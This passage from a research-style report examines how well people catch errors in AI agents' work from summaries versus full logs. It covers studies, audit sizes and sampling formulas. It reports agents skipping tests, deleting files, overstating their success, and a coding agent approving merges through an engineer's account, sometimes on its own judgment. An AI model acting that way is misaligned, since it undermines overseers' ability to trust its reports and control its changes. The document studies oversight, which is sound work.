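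For four of the tasks, participants had the agent's answer, links to the pages it had visited and a log of its steps. For the other four, they also had HANSEL. The tool uses a language model to pick out the pages the answer is based on, reopens them live with the agent's filters and search terms in place, and highlights the relevant parts. A participant who sees that the agent searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit can correct the location immediately.

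| | Log and source links | Log and evidence pages |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a correct answer when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Submitted a correct answer when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time for correct answers | 168 s | 130 s |
| Average confidence out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time savings were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy (82.1% against 75.0%) could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose by more than a point, but they still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of the 28 cases where the agent had made a mistake. According to Zhang and colleagues, some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were right.

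Both teams watched their participants work and told them their job was to verify. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants said they would not make the same effort in everyday life, especially for low-stakes tasks. But real reviewers often have the advantage of knowing things about their own project that study participants would not, such as which office sends the files.

### Why no study compares a summary with a log

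None of these experiments shows whether people catch fewer mistakes from a summary than from the log, because they compared different kinds of help added to a log. In the second Magentic-UI study, the full list of actions stayed on the screen beside each summary. In the third, the old interface already contained summaries of each group of actions and a closing summary, and the new interface added a specification to the same material. Both conditions in the *HANSEL* study included the log.

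Reviewers also don't always read the log when they have it. In the trials that participants got right with *HANSEL*, they went to the evidence pages first 96% of the time and to the log first 4% of the time. In the second Magentic-UI study, only half of the participants used the text log, while in the third every participant used it at some point.

These conditions all leave out two common situations. Some reviewers read only the agent's closing message, as several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues came close to doing, and others have the raw log but no summary. No agent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to one or the other and then scored whether they correctly accepted or rejected the run. The tests of trace viewers, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, gave every participant the same information and asked them to look things up.

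### Comparisons with other material

The closest comparisons with human participants use the written reasoning of language models, which is shorter than an agent's log and contains no actions. In *ReTrace*, participants judged whether a model's answer was correct, using either the raw reasoning or one of two visual summaries. They were right in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 16 of 18 with a timeline, and 17 of 18 with a diagram of nested blocks. The researchers attribute the high scores to easy questions, so the test could hardly have shown a difference. But one participant said a visualization had made them notice the model checking its work, which they had overlooked in the raw text.

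*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made hiring decisions with an AI's advice and saw no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. It reports that showing the reasoning raised trust and made people rely less on what only they knew. This matters for the date-bug run, where the most useful information is probably something that the user knows and the agent doesn't. But the reasoning in the experiment argued for a recommendation, whereas a log also contains test output and error messages that can count against the agent.

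Physicians in the heart-failure pilot described earlier lost no accuracy with structured summaries. But those summaries linked to the source documents, so the pilot is closer to a test of layered summaries than of a summary alone. It was also small, and physicians know much better what to look for in a chart than most reviewers do in an agent's log.

Language models are easier to test as reviewers than people, because researchers can control what they receive. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) showed six models the work of coding agents in several forms and measured how often each model rejected defective changes and how often it wrongly rejected acceptable ones. Models that saw only the changed code often missed omissions, because a list of changes does not show what the agent failed to do. In one set of nine real omissions, Llama-8B accepted all of them and GPT-4.1 caught 27%.

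Adding the full log did not solve this. None of the six models struck its best balance between catching defects and not rejecting good work when given the log, and Qwen-32B, a mid-sized model, caught only 17% of omissions with it. People may behave differently, and these are not the strongest current models. But a model processes the entire log, while a person would skim it, so the result is evidence that having the information is not enough.

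The models did catch more omissions when the researchers added a line naming what was missing. GPT-4.1's catch rate on 15 constructed omissions rose from 53% to 100%, and Llama-8B's from 7% to 100%. An empty section under the same heading did not have this effect. But the researchers knew what was missing because they had constructed the omissions. On real logs, the same kind of structured evidence led GPT-4.1 to catch 91% of the defects but also reject 86% of the acceptable changes, which is hardly better than rejecting everything.

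### How reliable the full log is as a standard

To measure what a summary makes people miss, researchers need to know what a careful reader would find in the whole log, but careful readers disagree. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators go through 50 failed runs, with 1,373 steps in total, and mark every step that contained an error. For each step they marked, annotators had to cite explicit evidence, such as a broken instruction or a contradicted tool result.

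The three annotators' agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.538). For example, if each annotator marked a third of all steps, a second annotator would confirm about 69% of the errors the first had found. The researchers kept only the 381 errors that all three had marked, or more than seven per run.

The annotators agreed even less on what became of the errors (kappa 0.378). Excluding the one error per run that caused the failure, they judged that the agent later repaired 205 of the remaining 331, that 104 still had an effect, and that 22 were harmless because nothing later depended on them. This classification matters more to a reviewer than the errors themselves, because a mistake the agent repaired seldom affects whether to accept the result.

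Agreement was much higher when annotators had to choose the single step that caused a failure. Kappa was 0.91 on customer-service tasks, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding tasks, which averaged 120. But these annotators knew why each run had failed and had suggestions from three language models. The coding figure also excludes 24 of the 110 labeled runs because no two annotators picked the same step in them. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a run has none of this help and doesn't know whether anything went wrong.

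People agree more easily on which steps are relevant. For *HANSEL*, two researchers labeled the steps in web runs that someone would need to see to verify the answer, about 3 of 12 on average, and reached a kappa of 0.80. Those runs were short, and the labelers were not looking for mistakes. But the contrast suggests that a summary can select the relevant steps well and still leave the reviewer with the harder task of finding mistakes in them.

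Some errors leave no trace in the log. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of the failed multi-agent runs they analyzed contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, although in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the log could therefore find evidence of most of these errors, but would need information from outside the log for the other 28%. The log also covers only what the agent did, so it may not show what the agent missed. Every participant in the third Magentic-UI study complained that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and one pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

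Programmers also miss many defects when they can examine the code itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect. The defective code passed the checks provided, and the researchers had warned participants that these covered only basic functionality. Participants could read, run and change the code, but they fixed only 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

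### Two explanations for the misses

One explanation is that summaries cause reviewers to miss mistakes. A summary draws attention to certain steps, and readers may treat the rest as safe, as radiologists did with unmarked parts of a mammogram. It also gives the run a sensible outline, so looking further feels unnecessary. This would explain why the flowchart had the lowest catch rate in the second Magentic-UI study, why so many participants cited a reasonable process, and why a tidier interface made people more confident in wrong answers.

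It does not explain the results of *Looks Fine to Me*, in which people had the code, not a summary, or why participants in the third Magentic-UI study caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both interfaces.

The other explanation is that checking an agent's work is hard in any format. A reviewer has to know what could have gone wrong, find the evidence and interpret it correctly, and changing the display mainly helps with finding the evidence. This fits the flat catch rates, the disagreement among trained annotators and the models that did no better with the full log. It also fits a finding cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. In a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, the method affected which problematic actions people came across more than their ability to correct them. Difficulty alone does not explain the rise in confidence, though, because people should have felt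 equally unsure if the task were equally hard with both interfaces.

The two explanations probably apply to different mistakes. In the date-bug run, almost any reviewer who sees the line "export test marked as skipped" will ask about it, so catching the skipped test depends on whether the report includes that line. The same is true of the deleted cache folder. But a reviewer who doesn't recognize the date assumption will miss it whether they read the summary, the code or the log.

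The programmers' behavior supports this division. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a planted defect, they did some checking beyond what was required. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund and getting a nonzero balance. They recognized the defect in 30 of those 35. Most failures therefore happened earlier, when people didn't know where to look and reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code.

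The models' results with named omissions suggest that a summary could help a great deal if it pointed to the right place in the run, but its writer would first have to know where that is.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning reviewers to see the agent's answer alone, a summary, the full log, or both the summary and the log. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses most of this design for exam-style questions. Its groups include people who see only a model's answer, people who also see the full reasoning, and people who see a summary of the reasoning, and everyone earns a bonus for each correct judgment. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers insert an error at a known step and ask participants to locate it. This method is also worth copying because the correct answer does not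 depend on annotators agreeing.

An experiment could give one group only the log and another only the summary. If the log group caught clearly more errors, the summaries would be causing some of the misses. If the groups did about equally well, the difficulty would be in the checking itself. The experiment would have to be larger than those so far. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 69% with reasonable certainty takes about 160 judgments of faulty runs per group, or 40 people judging four each, and somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to be similar. The third Magentic-UI study had 24 judgments per interface.

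## Deciding how much of a run to read

Until someone runs that experiment, reviewers have to choose between reading a report for a few minutes and reading a log for half an hour or more. The procedure below starts with the quickest reading and gives criteria for reading more. No study has tested the whole procedure.

### A reading procedure

1. Read the request again and note what a correct result requires, including anything the request leaves open.
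2. Read the facts that a program extracted, such as changed files, tests and deletions, before any prose.
3. Find the check behind each outcome claim in the report, and see what it covered and when it ran.
4. Open the log at every flagged step.
5. Read some runs in full, whatever their reports say.

In the date-bug run, a reviewer is most likely to catch the day-first assumption by rereading the request. A reviewer who notices that some files come from an American office will wonder about the dates before reading that the agent fixed them. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, surveyed the two engineers who review agents' code at Bashi AI, a London startup. Both said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the changed code.

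The program's facts come before the prose because people tend to stay anchored to whatever they read first, as the online shoppers did. These facts should come straight from the harness or the code platform, because at Bashi AI, a script that agents ran to merge changes recorded failed checks as passing.

The reviewer should read past a flagged step to see whether the agent fixed the problem. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in runs on desktop and web tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Recovery was less common in the web tasks, at 66 of 201 errors.

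Reading backward from a flagged step matters too, because that step may only be a symptom of an earlier error. In the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through and surfaced after a further 67% of the run. In a 60-step run, that would mean an error at about step 11 that became visible around step 51. A language model located these errors, and most of the runs were short question-answering tasks, so the exact positions may differ elsewhere.

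### When to read the whole log

Four conditions call for reading a run in full:

- The agent did something irreversible.
- A check failed, or the agent skipped or disabled one.
- Something changed that the request does not explain.
- The report does not state what remains undone.

The date-bug run meets all four.

Reading the log after an irreversible action may only help limit the damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise while the agents work. A harness can at least require approval before a deletion or a payment.

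Most self-reports, as agents now write them, would meet the last condition, so a team that applied it strictly would read nearly every log. It makes more sense to have the harness ask the agent directly, as suggested earlier, and to read the whole log when the answer is missing or conflicts with the program's facts.

### When full reading pays for itself

A calculation with invented values shows what the choice depends on. Suppose one run in ten has a serious error, and a reviewer catches 50% of these errors in 3 minutes with a summary or 75% in 25 minutes with the full log. The 50% is close to what people achieved in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but the 75% is a guess.

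With the summary, the reviewer misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 errors per run. With the log, the figure is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Full reading therefore prevents 0.025 missed errors per run and takes 22 extra minutes. It pays when a missed error costs more than

*c*\* = (*t*_log − *t*_sum) / (*q* × (*d*_log − *d*_sum)) = 22 / (0.1 × 0.25) = 880 minutes

where *t* is the reading time, *q* the share of runs with a serious error and *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The cost of a missed error means the extra cost compared with catching it in review, since the reviewer has to get the error fixed either way.

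Changing one value at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Break-even cost of a missed error |
|---|---|
| None | 880 minutes (15 hours) |
| 2% of runs have a serious error | 4,400 minutes (73 hours) |
| 30% of runs have a serious error | 293 minutes (5 hours) |
| The summary catches 30% | 489 minutes (8 hours) |
| The summary catches 70% | 4,400 minutes (73 hours) |
| The log catches 60% | 2,200 minutes (37 hours) |
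| The log catches 90% | 550 minutes (9 hours) |
| The log takes 3 hours to read | 7,080 minutes (118 hours) |

The result depends heavily on the gap between the detection rates of log readers and summary readers, which nobody has measured for agent runs. If log readers catch no more than summary readers, reading the full log is never worthwhile.

Each of the four conditions for full reading changes a value in the formula. An irreversible action increases the loss from a missed error. A failed check or an unexplained change makes an error more likely, and a report that leaves out unfinished work probably lowers the share of errors that its reader catches. If correcting the invoices in the date-bug run took two people two days, the missed error would take up 1,920 minutes, more than twice the break-even loss. Full reading would then be worth the time if the reviewer recognized the date assumption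 on seeing it.

Reading only the flagged steps is a compromise between reading the summary alone and reading the full log. Suppose it takes 8 minutes in total and catches 65% of serious errors. It is then better than the summary alone if missing an error would lose more than 333 minutes. Reading the rest of the log as well is worthwhile only if missing an error would lose more than 1,700 minutes, because the flagged steps have already exposed many of the errors.

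Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same break-even cost to judge AI tools in general, and also models how long a person should check a draft. If the chance of finding an error is the same in each further minute of looking, the best checking time is

*V*\* = κ ln(*q* / *q*†), with *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

Here κ is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one, *c* is the cost of a missed error, and *R* is the cost of repairing one found in review. Checking is not worthwhile when the error rate is below *q*†. With κ = 5 minutes, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, *q*† is about 0.85%. For these values, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on work with a 10% error rate and less than a minute on work with a 1% error rate.

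The model also gives the loss from misjudging the error rate. With these values, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, counting the damage from missed errors, compared with 7 minutes for one who thinks they are ten times more common. An unsure reviewer should therefore assume the higher rate. The model overestimates the chance of catching errors like the date assumption, which some reviewers would not find however long they looked.

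Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 9. The experiment used one model and no people, but it shows why a team needs to measure the error rate.

### Random audits

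A team can measure how often reports leave out errors by drawing finished and accepted runs at random and having someone read the whole log of each. The draw has to ignore how good the reports look, or the audit will miss errors in runs with reassuring reports.

Suppose 60 audits find no hidden errors, meaning serious errors that the reviewer missed. If the true rate of hidden errors were *p*, the chance of 60 clean audits would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the true rate is probably below about 5%. For *n* clean audits, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

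Auditors miss errors too, and if they catch only 75% of hidden errors, the limit from the same 60 clean audits is 6.5%. If one of the 60 audits finds an error, the limit for errors that auditors can detect rises from 4.9% to 7.7%.

At 25 minutes each, 60 audits take 25 hours. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean audits, or 125 hours. The result applies only to similar tasks done by the same agent, so a team that switches to a new model has to repeat the audits.

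*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. These audits test whether researchers understand the work their agents produced, but the same arithmetic applies to reading runs. If 5% of cases would fail, 14 audits give an even chance of finding a failure, 45 give a 90% chance and 90 give a 99% chance. The paper recommends choosing some audits at random or by sampling each part of the organization, and others because of warning signs. The random audits let a team track the failure rate over time, and the warning signs help find problems early when failures are rare.

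### How much review agents' work gets

Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, describes a policy that required every change to the main version of the product to have a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Both had to be on the exact revision that was merged. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges that the policy covered met these conditions on the record. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes it had made the decision itself, and nobody recorded which. A review record therefore needs to state who made the decision and what they read.

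Public projects also merge many of agents' pull requests without a recorded human review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the average project merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests this way, compared with 30.5% of people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, but 58% of those reviews involved only agents. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so both studies may undercount human reading.

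There is little evidence on how long review takes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but the difference was negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. Neither result measures how long reviewers spent reading.

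Lijo cites a more direct measurement from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished version. The review time was measured while they graded outputs for the benchmark, and may differ from review time at work.

### Choosing which runs people read

When agents produce more than people can read, someone has to choose which runs people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures from AI developers' own reports. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents a week. AI then filters and summarizes these further, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. These reviewers are looking for harmful behavior, not deciding whether to accept the work, but what they find depends almost entirely on the filter, so random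 audits of the unflagged transcripts are valuable.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a method for setting such a filter. They tested it on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also states its confidence. A rule accepts answers above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The share of correct results is then

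*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is now the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are correct, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. On half of the cases, the researchers looked for the threshold that met a target with the least review, including a safety margin. They then tested it on the other half.

Without review, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To reach 76% accuracy, the rule sent 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to a clinician but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the rule had to send all of its cases to a clinician.

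These results assume that 90% of reviewed cases end up correct, which the researchers did not measure. That seems optimistic unless the clinicians redo each audit, given how many wrong answers people accepted in the Magentic-UI studies. The formula also implies that about 16% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were wrong, and about 22% of GPT-5.4's, so a target this low suits only teams that can tolerate such errors.

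A coding agent's confidence may be a poor signal because these agents often overstate their success. The method works with other signals, so a team could instead use the number of skipped tests, deletions and unexplained changes.

A team can also direct people to specific parts of a run. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides scientific peer review into ten aspects and sends human reviewers to those where the model's assessment is most uncertain. For an agent run, a person might read the edits that depend on an unconfirmed assumption and leave the routine file searches to a model.

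A model can review every log first, but someone has to check how good its reviews are. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends auditing agents' reviews, and notes that human reviewers read only 33 of the 86 papers that the builders of one research system generated.

### Comparing two report formats

A team can test a new report format on runs with known faults, either found in earlier audits or planted by the team. The test also needs sound runs, because otherwise a format that makes reviewers reject everything would look perfect. Each reviewer judges some runs with the old format and others with the new one, and the team swaps the formats between reviewers so that each run is judged with both formats.

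| Record | What to count |
|---|---|
| Hits | Faulty runs that the reviewer rejects for the right reason |
| False alarms | Sound runs that the reviewer rejects |
| Time | Minutes until the decision, including any time in the log |
| Confidence | Ratings, kept separate for right and wrong decisions |

The choice of faults affects the result. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) gave AI reviewers design documents with three kinds of planted defect: omitted decisions, conflicts with requirements that appeared only in an earlier conversation, and defects visible in the document. A test of agent reports could similarly mix faults that the report mentions with faults that appear only in the log. The faults should also vary in severity, because a set of only blatant ones could hide a difference between formats. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system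 caught more errors as they became more blatant.

Suppose the old format has a hit rate of 75% and the team wants to know whether a shorter one lowers it to 60%. The number of faulty-run judgments needed for each format is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.75 − 0.60)² = 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225 ≈ 149

The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The sum in the second bracket measures how much the two hit rates vary by chance. If half of the runs are sound and half are faulty, each format needs about 300 judgments in total. With the more realistic rate of one faulty run in ten, it would need 1,500. The even split probably makes the hit rates look too high, though, since people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare.

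The formula treats the judgments as independent. The usual correction for repeated judgments by one person multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of faulty runs each person judges with a given format and ρ is the correlation between those judgments. With 10 runs per person and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 149 judgments to 283, or from 15 reviewers to 29. Having every reviewer use both formats reduces the requirement somewhat, because differences in skill between reviewers then largely cancel out.

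Judgments of the same run are also related, so having 150 people judge one faulty run would reveal little about other runs. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, reports that its result on planted defects disappeared after a correction for related cases. It also notes that the two groups it compared used the same eight cases, so they are not independent replications.

If the shorter format does lower the hit rate to 60%, the team still has to weigh the extra missed errors against the time saved. With one faulty run in ten, reviewers would miss 0.015 more errors per run. A format that saves six minutes per run is then worth adopting only if a missed error leads to less than 400 minutes of lost time.
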